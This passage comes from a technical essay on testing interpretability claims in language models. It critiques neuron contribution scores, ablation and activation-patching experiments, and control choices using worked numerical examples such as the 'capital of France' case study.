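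The query score extends the explanation one step back, but it is still a projection recorded on one run. It also does not account for the threshold in ReLU. Suppose three earlier vectors contribute 4, 2 and −5 to a neuron's input, giving an activation of 1. Removing the first vector would make the input −3, and removing the second would make it −1. The activation would be zero in both cases, so the two removals would have the same effect on the neuron even though the first vector's score is twice the second's.

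### Two ways of subtracting a vector

Yu and colleagues also asked what the attention layers were copying from "France". By layer 12, the stream at that position holds the embedding of the word plus the output of every earlier layer. They subtracted these vectors one at a time from the input to the attention layer and measured the change in how strongly the layer's output favored Paris over London. They did this both with the attention weights recomputed and with them held fixed.

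The two procedures can give very different results, because a vector can supply part of what a head copies from a position and also raise the head's attention weight on that position. Suppose a head gives "France" a weight of 0.5, and the vector there would add 6 to the logit difference at full weight, so the head adds 3. Suppose also that an early feed-forward layer supplied 1 of the 6. If we subtract that layer's output and keep the weight at 0.5, the head adds 2.5, a loss of 0.5. But if the head had attended to "France" largely because of that layer, the recomputed weight might be only 0.1, and the head would add 0.5, a loss of 2.5.

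Almost every earlier vector affected the result when the attention weights were recomputed, but when they were held fixed, the embedding of "France" mattered more than any other vector. Yu and colleagues infer that the earlier layers mainly influence which positions the heads attend to, and that the matrices the heads use for copying can extract "Paris" from the embedding of "France" alone.

That is a reasonable reading of the two results together, but the claim that these matrices hold the knowledge relies on the second procedure, which takes the attention pattern as given. The first procedure points to a computation spread over most of the network below layer 12, and a model that failed to attend to "France" wouldn't produce "Paris" however good its copying matrices were. The first result is also open to question, because subtracting an entire layer's output gives the attention layer an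 input unlike those it received in training, which may cause some of the widespread sensitivity.

*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) gives some outside support for the point about the embedding. It reports a head in GPT-2 Small that produces capital cities from a country's embedding alone, although it attributes most of the conversion from country to capital to a later feed-forward layer.

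### Cities, capitals and years

The other half of the conclusion, that feed-forward neurons hold the knowledge that Paris is a capital, depends on reading lists of tokens. Geva and colleagues tested how far such lists can be trusted in this model. They had graduate students look for patterns in the top 30 tokens of real neurons and of random vectors with the same mean and spread. The students connected 55.1% of the real neurons' tokens to a concept, compared with 22.7% of the random vectors' tokens. So the lists carry information, but readers also find patterns in noise. Every pattern the students found in this model's random vectors was a group of names, which make up a large part of its vocabulary.

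The case study has no such control. Chance alone is unlikely to explain why neuron 1105's top ten tokens are all towns or cities, but the way the neurons were selected might partly explain it. City names probably have similar columns in the unembedding matrix because they occur in similar contexts. If so, almost any vector chosen because it favours "Paris" will favour other cities too. The right control would be random vectors with an equally large projection on "Paris".

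Even if the neuron represents something real, "capital" is a poor description of it. Only three of its top ten tokens (London, Brussels and Baghdad) are present-day national capitals. The others include Philadelphia, Nagasaki and Sleaford, a small town in Lincolnshire. The revised version also applies the method to GPT-2 Medium, where the top tokens for a neuron that helps to predict "Paris" include Pittsburgh, Atlanta, Montreal and Chicago. The revision describes the stored knowledge as "Paris is a capital/city", which fits the lists better but does not explain how the model rules out Bordeaux, which is also a city.

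These neurons may favour well-known cities rather than capitals. Bordeaux is much less prominent than Paris, so using it as the foil doesn't separate the two explanations. The prompts about Britain and Germany don't help, because London and Berlin are also the largest cities in their countries. Turkey would be a better test, because its capital is Ankara but neuron 1105 has Istanbul among its top tokens. If the neuron also activated on "The capital of Turkey is" and pushed the model towards Istanbul, the description "capital" would be wrong.

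Other labels in the analysis are also imprecise. The revision says that an unhelpful neuron in layer 12 has tokens related to cities at the bottom of its list, and cites this as support for the account. But the ten printed tokens are mostly countries and nationalities, such as "Argentina", "Chilean" and "Thai", and only "Seoul" is a city.

The neuron that fits the account least well favours Paris over Bordeaux but has nineteenth-century years among its top tokens. Yu and colleagues allow that this may be a coincidence, which is plausible because layers 11 to 13 contain 12,288 neurons and some of them will separate any two words by accident. But the same could be true of some of the city neurons. They accept a neuron as part of the mechanism when its tokens fit the prompt and allow for coincidence when they don't, although they found both kinds with the same score. Without an independent check,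 we can't tell whether the year neuron is an accident or the model uses it.

### The experiment on 1,000 sentences

Yu and colleagues support the choice of score with a larger experiment. They sampled 1,000 sentences from the model's training data and, in each feed-forward layer, picked ten neurons by each of four methods. They compared how strongly the chosen neurons promoted the predicted word.

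| How the ten neurons were chosen | Result |
|---|---|
| Log-probability increase | 1.75 |
| Rank of the predicted word in the neuron's token list | 1.73 |
| Activation times length of the neuron's output vector | 0.15 |
| Activation alone | 0.05 |

The proposed method wins, but this was almost guaranteed because its selection rule differs from the measure of success only in details such as whether one takes the logarithm. If we rank neurons by how much each one raises a word and take the top ten, no other ten can have a larger total on that measure. Vocabulary rank also has an advantage because it selects neurons that favour the predicted word. The other two methods don't use that word, so their low scores are unsurprising.

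The experiment does show that the more complicated score adds little. Vocabulary rank ignores what is already in the residual stream, yet its result is only about 1% lower. The comparison also shows that the most active neurons in a layer usually contribute little to the word the model predicts. Finding out which method identifies the neurons that the model depends on would require a measure that none of the methods calculates in advance, such as the damage done by removing the neurons.

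### How strong a claim the case supports

Besides the possible coincidence and the approximate treatment of normalisation, Yu acknowledges that contributions are spread widely. Across the 1,000 sentences, the ten highest-scoring neurons in a layer account on average for at most 35% of that layer's total, so a table of a few neurons leaves out most of what the layer does. Contributions are more concentrated in upper layers, but Yu adds that this may be mainly because fewer neurons contribute there. Yu also warns that every neuron affects tens of thousands of token pairs, so editing one to change a fact could easily change something else.

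The case fully supports the projection claim, one of the four claims that a contribution score can be used to make. On this prompt, attention layers 12 to 15 write vectors that favour Paris over London, and feed-forward layers 11 to 13 write vectors that favour Paris over Bordeaux.

Because this model has no final normalisation, the projection also gives the direct effect of zeroing a component exactly, apart from the sign. It does not give the effect of replacing the component's output with one recorded on a prompt about Italy.

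The paper doesn't support a claim about total effects, because Yu and colleagues ablate none of the neurons they name. Their subtractions do change the input to an attention layer, but they measure the result at that layer and don't run the rest of the network to see whether the model still answers "Paris". The layers above 13 might make up for the loss of a city neuron or amplify it. Agarwal (2026) later intervened on this type of prompt in *Relation Before Entity*, using activation patching in four newer models, and found that information about the relation begins to control the output well before information about the country does.

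People would most like to make the claim about function, but the evidence supports the first half of the conclusion better than the second. "Attention copies something about France to the last position" is consistent with the position, the token lists and the prompts about other countries. "Feed-forward neurons store the fact that Paris is a capital" goes well beyond the evidence, because the lists fit "city" or "famous city" at least as well and nothing in the case study distinguishes between these descriptions.

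## What a case study needs in order to count as a test

The France case could not separate "capital" from "famous city" because its results fit both descriptions. To turn such a case into a test, the researcher has to find, before looking at the neurons, a result that the claim and its rivals predict differently.

### Naming the result that would refute the claim

Suppose a researcher claims that the feed-forward neurons that favour "Paris" over "Bordeaux" carry the information that the answer is a capital. They can test this by comparing "The capital city of Turkey is" with "The largest city of Turkey is", which differ by one word and have the answers Ankara and Istanbul. If the neurons carry "capital", their combined contribution to the logit of "Ankara" minus that of "Istanbul" should be higher on the first prompt. If they favour famous cities, the contribution should be about the same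 on both. A researcher who states in advance that the second result would refute the claim can't later reinterpret the neurons as representing places in general.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role. To establish its role, researchers must state the operation they think the component performs and derive predictions that rival accounts don't share. In the paper's zebra finch example, briefly silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's song immediately, but destroying the region disrupts it only temporarily. The silencing experiment alone would suggest that the region produces the song, but the bird's recovery suggests that the sudden silencing also disturbed other regions.

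The foil, Istanbul, rules out the possibility that the neurons raise all city names equally. The counterfactual prompt controls for a constant preference for one of the two words, which makes a matched pair more convincing than a single prompt. Suppose the neurons contribute −1 to the Ankara–Istanbul difference on the capital prompt and −3 on the largest-city prompt. They favour Istanbul both times, perhaps because it is the more common word, but subtracting the second result from the first cancels this preference and leaves a shift of 2 towards Ankara when the prompt asks for the capital.

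Changing only one thing in a prompt can be hard. In the experiments in *What Would Falsify It?*, a sentence before a multiple-choice question said that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The experiments examined whether the model drew on that sentence when it later explained its answer. The counterfactual prompt named a different wrong option but kept the answer to be explained the same. The expert therefore agreed with that answer in one version and disagreed in the other, and the design can't separate the effect of this change from the effect of naming a different option. An earlier version had deleted the sentence about the expert, which shifted every later token and spoiled the comparison.

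### Choosing prompts and components before seeing the results

If a striking pattern arises by accident in one neuron in a thousand, about 66 of the 65,536 neurons in the France model will show it. Searching through many prompts can also turn up accidental patterns. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that papers often report carefully selected examples without reporting failures or how many cases the explanation covers.

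For the capital study, the researcher could include every country whose capital is not its largest city, as long as the names of both cities are single tokens. The researcher would use half of the countries to select the neurons and the other half to test them. If the researcher keeps only the prompts that the model answers correctly, the report should state how many were dropped, because the neurons may behave differently when the model fails.

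*What Would Falsify It?* uses a stricter procedure. A formula assigns each question, based on its identity, to one of three sets, which are used for developing the method, settling the remaining choices, and testing. The experimenter analyses the test set only once, and intervenes at the layer where the expert's choice can be decoded best, never the one where the intervention works best. This guards against trying layers or methods until one gives a favourable result.

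### An outcome that the score does not already contain

A component's high score may reflect the formula more than the model, so a case study needs to measure the component's effect separately. The France case didn't do this, because it used nearly the same quantity to select neurons and to judge the selection. The usual way to measure the effect is to remove or replace the components and see how the answer changes. Barez and colleagues recommend calculating the correlation between a component's score and the measured effect of intervening on it over many prompts, and also reporting the average error. The average error is needed because a score that is always ten times too large would still correlate perfectly with the effect.

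In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set numerical thresholds for such comparisons before the analysis. McCann trained two-layer transformers to check nested brackets and required an explanation of a model to meet four conditions.

| What the explanation must match | Threshold | Error it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output probabilities | Average divergence below 0.0001 | The explanation gives different answers |
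| The model's weights, after allowing for equivalent arrangements | Mean squared error below 0.001 | It gives the same answers with different weights |
| The effects of replacing single components with their averages | Correlation above 0.99 | It reaches the answers by different internal routes |
| The losses after ablating single components | Correlation above 0.99 | It misjudges how important each component is |

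McCann originally planned to predict the effects in the third row by attribution patching, which multiplies a gradient by the change in activation instead of running the patched model. The correlations between predicted and measured effects were −0.22, −0.19, −0.63, 0.11 and 0.59 in five toy models, and 0.05 in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. McCann's explanation is that after training converges, the gradient of the loss is small and noisy, so extrapolating from it over a large change fails.

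The finding is a serious warning about attribution patching, but three negative correlations do not show that its predictions are systematically reversed. Each toy result comes from ten components, too few to distinguish a correlation of −0.2 from zero, and the Pythia result comes from six layers and eight text sequences. The explanation also concerns the loss, which training minimises, so it may not apply to case studies that use a logit difference.

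McCann then switched to integrated gradients, and the correlations rose above 0.9995 in the toy models and to 0.98 in Pythia. But when only one activation changes at a time, integrated gradients equals the measured effect, apart from numerical error, so this test could not fail, as McCann acknowledges. The test on the weights could not fail either, because the explanation was built from the model's own weights. The comparison of outputs could fail, and its result was 1.74 times the threshold. When McCann used one model's explanation to predict effects in separately trained models, the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69. A threshold fixed in advance therefore gives little protection if the researcher can still change the predictor, or if the predictor and the outcome are mathematically the same.

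### Controls

Even a real effect on an independent outcome may have nothing to do with capitals. Controls check for this by repeating the experiment with something that lacks the claimed property.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out | Version for the capital study |
|---|---|---|
| Random components | Changing any neurons in these layers would have this effect | The same number of random neurons from layers 11 to 13 |
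| Equally active components | Any large change to the stream would have this effect | Neurons whose outputs are as long but point elsewhere |
| Unrelated task | The neurons matter for language in general | The choice between "has" and "have" |
| Untrained network | The procedure finds such patterns in anything | Randomised neurons, selected in the same way |

In *What Would Falsify It?*, the control with random components changed the conclusion. In an early experiment, the top 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of a hint's effect on the model's answer, 2.85 times as much as a random set from the same layers. When the experimenter measured the effect over the full sequence instead of at one position, the ratio fell to 1.28, and one random component reproduced 104% of the effect.

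The choice of control can also decide the result. The same work found a direction in the residual stream from which the expert's choice could be read almost perfectly, and editing the stream along it changed the explanation. A random direction with the same overall statistics as the activations had a smaller effect, so the fitted direction seemed special. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The rule fixed in advance required this control to reproduce less than 50%, with the whole confidence interval below 50%. The paper classes such a failure as "not established", because the model might still use the information by a route the experiment did not test.

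When the control is an unrelated task, Barez and colleagues propose a specificity score, which divides the effect on the target task by the sum of the absolute effects on the target and all the control tasks. If removing the neurons lowers the Ankara–Istanbul difference by 3, changes the "has"–"have" difference by 1 and changes a prediction about months by 2, the specificity is 0.5. Adding a control task can never raise the score, so it depends on the number of control tasks as well as on the neurons.

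### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time, which didn't correct for the number of comparisons, found places in its brain that apparently predicted the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

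The experiments use probes, simple models trained to read a property from a network's activations. In BERT, an older language model, probes at every layer told positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing, but at no layer did the results differ significantly from those for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the probes identified parts of speech, only the middle layers gave significantly different results from the random copies. A third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a Pythia model. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. Predictions from the trained layers were only slightly better than those from layers with random weights, although by the end of the network the difference was clearly larger than chance. Much of what a probe finds in a deep layer may therefore have been present in the input tokens.

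The paper also describes a simple way to calculate a p-value. If the researcher runs the procedure on $B$ random networks and $m$ of them give a result at least as good as the real one, then

$$p = \frac{m+1}{B+1}$$

If none of 20 random networks matches the real result, $p$ is about 0.048. Several other controls, such as randomising one block of the network or shuffling the labels, take less compute. They need no retraining and can require only one run.

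Contribution scores need a different version of this control. In a network with entirely random weights, the unembedding columns for city names would be unrelated, so the token lists would look like noise and almost any trained neuron would beat them. A harder control, which the France case lacked, is to select random output vectors that favour "Paris" and use the trained unembedding to produce their token lists.

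### New prompts and surprising results

A description may fit only the prompts the researcher derived it from, so the last step is to predict the results on new prompts. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used chat-formatted text to identify a feature for refusing requests, and the feature failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

A successful prediction is stronger evidence for a claim when rival explanations make the result less likely. Suppose a result has a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true. If its probability under the rival explanations is 0.6, observing it multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 1.5. If that probability is 0.01, the odds rise by a factor of 90. A neuron favouring "London" on a prompt about Britain is like the first case, because the famous-city reading also predicts it. The answer "Sacramento" after the *MicroLens* swap of Texas for California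 is closer to the second, because few rival explanations would predict that particular word.

Case studies of models whose mechanism is already known are convincing because researchers can check the explanation directly. Mistakes offer some of the same advantage in ordinary models, because a score that tracks the model's computation can then differ from one that tracks the right answer. The two scores tend to agree when the model answers correctly.

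### A head that pushes A towards Q

In *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) give the best worked example of an explained error. They gave GPT-2 Small prompts such as "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", where the next letter should be "O". The foil was whichever other capital letter had the highest logit.

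They first used activation patching, with prompts that had a different third word, to look for the attention heads that the task depends on. Heads 10.10, 8.11 and 9.9 had the largest effects (the first number is the layer). Further experiments suggested that these heads attend to the third word and copy its capital letter.

Next they searched for prompts that the model got wrong. Their algorithm started with a prompt that the model answered correctly, used gradients to move the third word's embedding in the direction that favoured a wrong answer, and replaced the word with the noun whose embedding was nearest to the result. They repeated this until they had 1,000 prompts that the model got wrong. Third words beginning with A were over-represented by a reported factor of 6, and those beginning with S by a factor of 3.

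They then applied direct logit attribution to the mistakes on A. All three heads contributed against the right letter, head 10.10 by far the most. When they projected its output onto each capital letter, it consistently favoured Q. The results for S were similar, with Q again favoured.

The logit difference is negative on every mistake, and the contributions add up to it, so at least one contribution had to be negative. But it could have come from any head, or from a feed-forward layer. Among the heads, the strongest negative contribution came from one that activation patching on correct answers had already singled out, which supports the claim that this head matters to the task. The result also counts against the simplest description of the head, that it copies the initial of the third word, because it would then favour A on these prompts.

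The claim that head 10.10 causes the mistakes goes further than the evidence. The main text reports no experiment that removes the head on the misclassified prompts to see whether the model then answers correctly, and it does not give the share of mistakes in which the model chose Q. It also does not compare these prompts with words beginning with A that the model handles correctly. Since Q appears for both A and S, the head may favour Q on many prompts regardless of the letter, which would not explain why these prompts fail. Q could also rank first partly because a raw projection depends on the length of each letter's unembedding column. Running the same projection on correctly answered prompts would address both doubts.

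### Proposed standards

Patching experiments like this one rest on assumptions that papers rarely state. One is that inserting an activation doesn't open a route the model doesn't normally use. If it does, the effect on the answer is real but shows little about how the model usually produces that answer. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined how ten interpretability papers handled such assumptions. Six discussed some of them, but none had a section on them. None tested an assumption in a way that could have refuted the causal claim, although three included a partial check. Five papers used a measure of success, such as the size of an ablation effect, in place of an argument about causes, and three more partly did so.

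Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and used a single coder, so the counts don't estimate how common the problem is. In their extension to 30 papers, the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details. An abstract could hardly show whether the main text has a section on assumptions, so finding no such section in any of the 30 is almost no evidence that the papers lack one. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all.

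Lin and Liu propose a rule that does not depend on the counts. A paper should state in its abstract whether its claim is causal and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. The main text should list the assumptions. For each one, it should give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a result that would count against it, and explain what would change if the assumption were false. Lin and Liu recognise that such sections could become boilerplate and ask reviewers to watch for this.

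*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds the requirement that researchers report all the explanations that fit equally well, not just one of them. For example, suppose two nodes in a network, A and B, both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Setting either node to 0 while keeping the other leaves every output unchanged. A paper that named only A would therefore report a perfect result, and preferring the smallest explanation would not decide between A and B, because they are equally small. Only a further intervention, such as setting B to 1 when the input is 0, would show that the explanation is incomplete.

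The other proposals mostly agree about what to report and differ in emphasis. Lee and colleagues want claims precise enough to use in repairing a model, which requires a stable unit, predictable effects from changing it, and clear criteria for success. Barez and colleagues want standard measurements that allow comparisons between methods, but admit that any threshold for success is partly arbitrary and that their full protocol may require too many resources for large studies.

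### The case for exploration

The France case meets almost none of these standards, but it was probably worth publishing. It describes a country contribution added to a city contribution, which resembles later accounts of factual recall. A researcher required to name a refuting result first could not have begun with this case, because nobody yet knew which components to make claims about. Hu and colleagues treat even the choice between neurons, heads and larger groups as a hypothesis, and forming a hypothesis usually requires exploring the model.

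Fixing a design too early can also preserve a mistake. The first method in *What Would Falsify It?* used a single axis to represent the expert's choice, which could not work for a choice among several options. It failed during development, and that failure led to a better method. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* states that its framework does not apply to work meant to generate hypotheses.

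This argument doesn't justify presenting an exploratory study's conclusion as a finding about how the model works, or leaving out controls that take one extra run. An exploratory paper can make a later test much easier by reporting how many prompts and components the researchers examined, including the ones that didn't fit, such as the neuron in the France case that favoured nineteenth-century years. It can also set some prompts aside for that test, because researchers who look at every country while forming the idea of a "capital" neuron have no fresh countries left to test it on.

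## Removing the components that a score selects

To test a contribution score against a result that isn't already part of the score, researchers usually remove the few highest-scoring components, run the model again and measure how much less likely the correct answer becomes. They then repeat this with other rankings, removing the same number of components each time. If the score finds components that the model relies on, removing them should lower the probability of the correct answer more than removing those chosen by another ranking.

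Yu and Ananiadou added this test, which the 2023 study of the France prompt lacked, in their 2024 paper. They used GPT-2 Large (2019) and Llama-7B (2023), so the figures are now of historical interest, but the case is unusually well documented.

### Ten neurons and eight rankings

The prompts came from the TriviaQA dataset, and the answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. Yu and Ananiadou kept a sentence only if the correct token was among the model's ten most likely and ranked above every other word of its type. This left 1,350 sentences for GPT-2 Large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. For each sentence they ranked the feed-forward neurons in eight ways, set the parameters of the top ten to zero, and ran the model again.

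| Ranking of neurons | Uses the answer | Uses the activation | Probability of the answer, Llama-7B | Probability of the answer, GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | | | 21.5% | 7.1% |
| Log-probability increase | Yes | Yes | 9.2% | 3.4% |
| Probability increase | Yes | Yes | 10.0% | 3.7% |
| Log-probability from the neuron's output alone | Yes | Yes | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| Activation divided by the answer's rank in the neuron's token list | Yes | Yes | 13.0% | 4.0% |
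| Answer's rank in the neuron's token list | Yes | No | 18.1% | 5.8% |
| Length of the output vector | No | No | 21.3% | 7.1% |
| Activation times length | No | Yes | 22.6% | 8.1% |
| Activation | No | Yes | 22.9% | 8.6% |

The third score is the closest to direct logit attribution. It applies the final output step to the neuron's output $c$ as if nothing else were in the stream:

$$\log p_w(c) = c \cdot u_w - \log \sum_v e^{\,c \cdot u_v}$$

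When $c$ is small, the last term is close to a constant plus the average logit contribution over the vocabulary, so the ranking nearly matches that of centred direct logit attribution.

Removing the components selected by log-probability increase did the most damage in both models, including on the two other measures, the mean log-probability and the reciprocal of the answer's rank. A few sentences with high probabilities can dominate an average of probabilities, so the mean log-probability better reflects the typical sentence. In Llama it fell from −2.24 to −3.91, equivalent to a drop in probability from 10.6% to 2.0%. Selecting components by probability increase lowered the probability to 2.8%, and selecting them by the score based on the neuron's output alone lowered it to 3.5%.

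The largest gap in the table is between rankings that use the answer and those that don't. Removing the most active neurons even made the answer slightly more likely, probably because, as Yu and Ananiadou suggest, many of them favour competing words. The length of the output vector depends only on the model's weights, so ranking by it picks the same ten neurons for every sentence, which makes it a weak baseline. The four scores that use both the answer and the activation differ only modestly, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Which score comes second in Llama also depends on the measure. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a useful score needs both the answer and the activation, but only weak evidence for preferring log-probability increase to direct logit attribution.

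Removing the components is still a real test, because every later layer recomputed after the removal and none of the eight scores included the result. Later layers could have compensated for the loss, so that removing even a high-scoring selection did little damage.

The filter excluded most of the sentences that the models got wrong, and those would have been a harder test. Yu and Ananiadou don't report how many sentences it removed.

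They also acknowledge that they did not compare their score with causal or gradient-based methods. The natural comparison would be with the damage measured when each neuron is removed separately. Llama-7B has 352,256 feed-forward neurons, so this would take about 1.1 billion runs to do for every sentence, but testing a sample of neurons on a few sentences would have been feasible. Without such a reference, we know that one score selected a more damaging set of ten neurons than seven others did, but not how close it came to the most damaging set.

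### Three hundred neurons

In a second experiment, Yu and Ananiadou removed 100 feed-forward neurons and 200 "attention neurons" for each sentence. An attention neuron is one column of a head's output matrix, so each of Llama's heads has 128. The answer's probability fell by 99.2% in GPT-2 Large and 99.6% in Llama. (An appendix gives 98.7% and 97.1% in its text, but the table beside it matches the higher figures.) Removing 300 random neurons lowered the probability by 0.14%.

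The contrast is striking because 300 neurons are about 0.06% of those in Llama. But random neurons are a weak control because most of them probably contribute very little to the prediction of a particular word. The comparison therefore shows only that removing just any 300 neurons doesn't destroy the answer. Removing equally active neurons from the same layers would have been a harder test.

When a removal lowers the answer's probability by more than 99%, we also can't use it to compare methods. On questions about languages, the scores of the removed neurons in Llama sum to 11.4. If we read that sum as a predicted loss of log-probability, the removal should divide the answer's probability by about 90,000. The observed fall of 99.6% divides it by 250. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one comes from averaging log-probabilities and the other from averaging probabilities.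 But a result so close to zero can't show whether the scores are accurate, so removing ten neurons is the more informative experiment.

Yu and Ananiadou also argue from the scores themselves, noting that the top 200 attention neurons and the top 100 feed-forward neurons have about the same total score as all the neurons of their kind. This match depends on positive and negative scores cancelling. For questions about languages, cancellation reduces a positive total of 77.4 in Llama's feed-forward layers to a net 2.5. In GPT-2 Large, the net total for the same questions is 0.0 while the top 100 sum to 4.2, so the totals do not match.

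The removal results are consistent with the cancellation if the prediction is a small difference between two large opposing sums, because a small reduction in one sum is then enough to change the prediction. Removing the neurons with the most negative scores should also raise the answer's probability sharply, but the paper doesn't report that experiment, so it tests only the positive half of the ranking.

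The 300 removed neurons differ from sentence to sentence. For capitals in Llama, only 18 neurons rank in the top 300 on more than half of the sentences. Most of the removed neurons therefore matter to particular sentences, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that a fixed group of neurons stores knowledge of capitals.

The same procedure gives some support to the query scores, which the France study never tested by removal. Yu and Ananiadou removed 1,000 feed-forward neurons that help activate the attention neurons with the highest contribution scores. The answer's probability fell by 95% in both models, compared with 1.1% when they removed 1,000 random neurons. A researcher who relied on contribution scores alone could have missed many of these neurons.

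### Removing heads on unrelated questions

Yu and Ananiadou's experiment on attention heads provides a better control. For each type of answer, they removed the top 1% of heads (seven in GPT-2 Large and ten in Llama) and tested the model on all six types. In Llama, the probability of the answer fell by 48.2% on average for the type used to select the heads, but by only 8.7% for unrelated types, such as colours when the heads were selected for countries. The figures for GPT-2 Large were 53.3% and 9.5%.

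This rules out the possibility that removing those heads simply breaks the model. It also uses the same heads for every sentence of a type, so it is more relevant to a general claim than the experiment with 300 neurons.

However, the heads are not specific to one kind of fact. Languages, capitals and countries share many of their top heads, and removing the heads selected for one of these types damaged the others about as much. In Llama, one pairing of capitals with languages gave a fall of 58%, compared with 50% for capitals with their own heads. The heads might carry information about places in general, or help the model use a place named in the question. Either explanation fits these results as well as Yu and Ananiadou's description of them as "knowledge heads".

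### What to put in a component's place

Removing a component means replacing its output with another value, and the choice of value can change how components rank. Suppose a neuron adds 3 to the logit of "Paris" on the French prompt, 2.5 on the Italian prompt, and 2 on average over ordinary text. Setting the neuron to zero lowers the logit on the French prompt by 3, replacing it with its average lowers the logit by 1, and replacing it with its value on the Italian prompt lowers the logit by 0.5. A neuron that added 3 on every prompt would look just as important under zero ablation, but removing it would have no effect under the other two replacements.

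Zero ablation measures everything the neuron adds, including any boost it gives the word regardless of the prompt. It is a suitable test of whether the model depends on the neuron, but not of whether the neuron carries information about France. Replacing the neuron's value with its value from the Italian prompt is a better test of that.

Zero is also a more typical value for some components than for others. GPT-2's activation function gives values near zero for any clearly negative input, so a single neuron is often close to zero. A head's output is almost never zero. As with the subtractions in the France study, setting it to zero may give later layers an unfamiliar input, which may cause some of the damage.

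The same concern arises when researchers remove words from a prompt. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, discuss a softer test that keeps each input token with a probability equal to its attribution score. This reduces the problem of unnatural inputs, but methods with higher scores keep more tokens. A method whose scores average 0.8 keeps about 80% of the tokens, while one whose scores average 0.3 keeps about 30%. If the test measures whether the kept tokens are enough to reproduce the prediction, the first method has an advantage unrelated to how it ranks the tokens. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the tokens.

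Yu and Ananiadou removed the same number of neurons each time, but ten very active neurons add more to the stream than ten quiet ones. This difference can't by itself explain why removing the neurons ranked highest by log-probability increase did so much damage. Ranking by activation times length selects the neurons with the largest outputs, and in their table, removing those made the answer slightly more likely.

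### A direction that works without being used

Activation patching replaces an activation with one the model produced on another prompt, rather than with zeros. But researchers often want to replace only part of an activation, such as the direction they think represents a concept. The resulting activation can be one that the model would not produce on either prompt. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how such a patch can change the model's answer through a pathway that is normally inactive.

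To patch along a direction $v$ of length one, the researcher changes only the coordinate along $v$:

$$\text{patched}_B = \text{act}_B + \big(v \cdot \text{act}_A - v \cdot \text{act}_B\big)\, v$$

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between prompts A and B but doesn't affect any later part of the model, so it is causally disconnected. The second can change the answer but is zero on both prompts, so it is dormant. Let $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the unit vector halfway between the two coordinate axes.

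| State | Disconnected coordinate | Dormant coordinate | Contribution to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt B | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, patched from A along $v$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B, patched from A along the direction perpendicular to $v$ | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| B, with the whole activation from A | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Patching the whole activation has no effect, because the model doesn't use this component to distinguish the prompts. Patching only along $v$ does change the answer, because the disconnected coordinate differs between the prompts and the patch transfers half of that difference to the dormant coordinate.

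Feed-forward layers are especially prone to this. Each one in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons that write to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the neurons' activations have no effect on the stream. The activations along some of these directions will usually differ between two prompts. Makelov and colleagues found a real example with distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer. The direction seemed to represent the position of a name in the sentence, although earlier work had found that its layer contributed almost nothing to the task.

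They also found the effect in factual recall. Patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of the layer's weights, so an edit can make a model state a different fact even if the edited layer never stored the original. This could explain why Hase and colleagues had found that such edits work whether or not the fact is in the weights being edited.

The same algebra could also mean that the component contains two active directions that normally cancel, and that the patch disturbs only one of them. Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that so many feed-forward layers contain cancelling pairs. They do not advise against patching parts of activations. On the same task, they found a direction that does represent the name's position and confirmed its role with further experiments. They consider patches to the residual stream less vulnerable to the illusion.

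Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?* that other researchers dispute the dormant-pathway account, and they offer a more general test. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole state. In the table above, the two parts contribute 1 and −1, which sum to 0, the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state shifts the answer in the opposite direction.

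In a film-review task on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, patching a learned direction in the final state moved the answer 3.0 times as far as patching the entire state. The ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8 across six small models. Distributed alignment search normally trains the direction to produce a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained it to match the effect of switching the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. A large effect from a learned direction therefore partly reflects the training objective, and researchers should report the effect of patching the whole state beside it.

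The neuron scores in the Llama experiment follow a similar pattern: the top 100 feed-forward neurons have a higher total score than all the feed-forward neurons combined. Neurons selected because they push strongly towards the answer will often look more important than the whole layer.

### The gradient shortcut

Patching every component separately is expensive, so researchers often use attribution patching, the shortcut that predicted effects poorly in McCann's experiments. If $M$ is the output measure, such as the answer's log-probability, and $\delta$ is the change that the patch would make to an activation $a$, then

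$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

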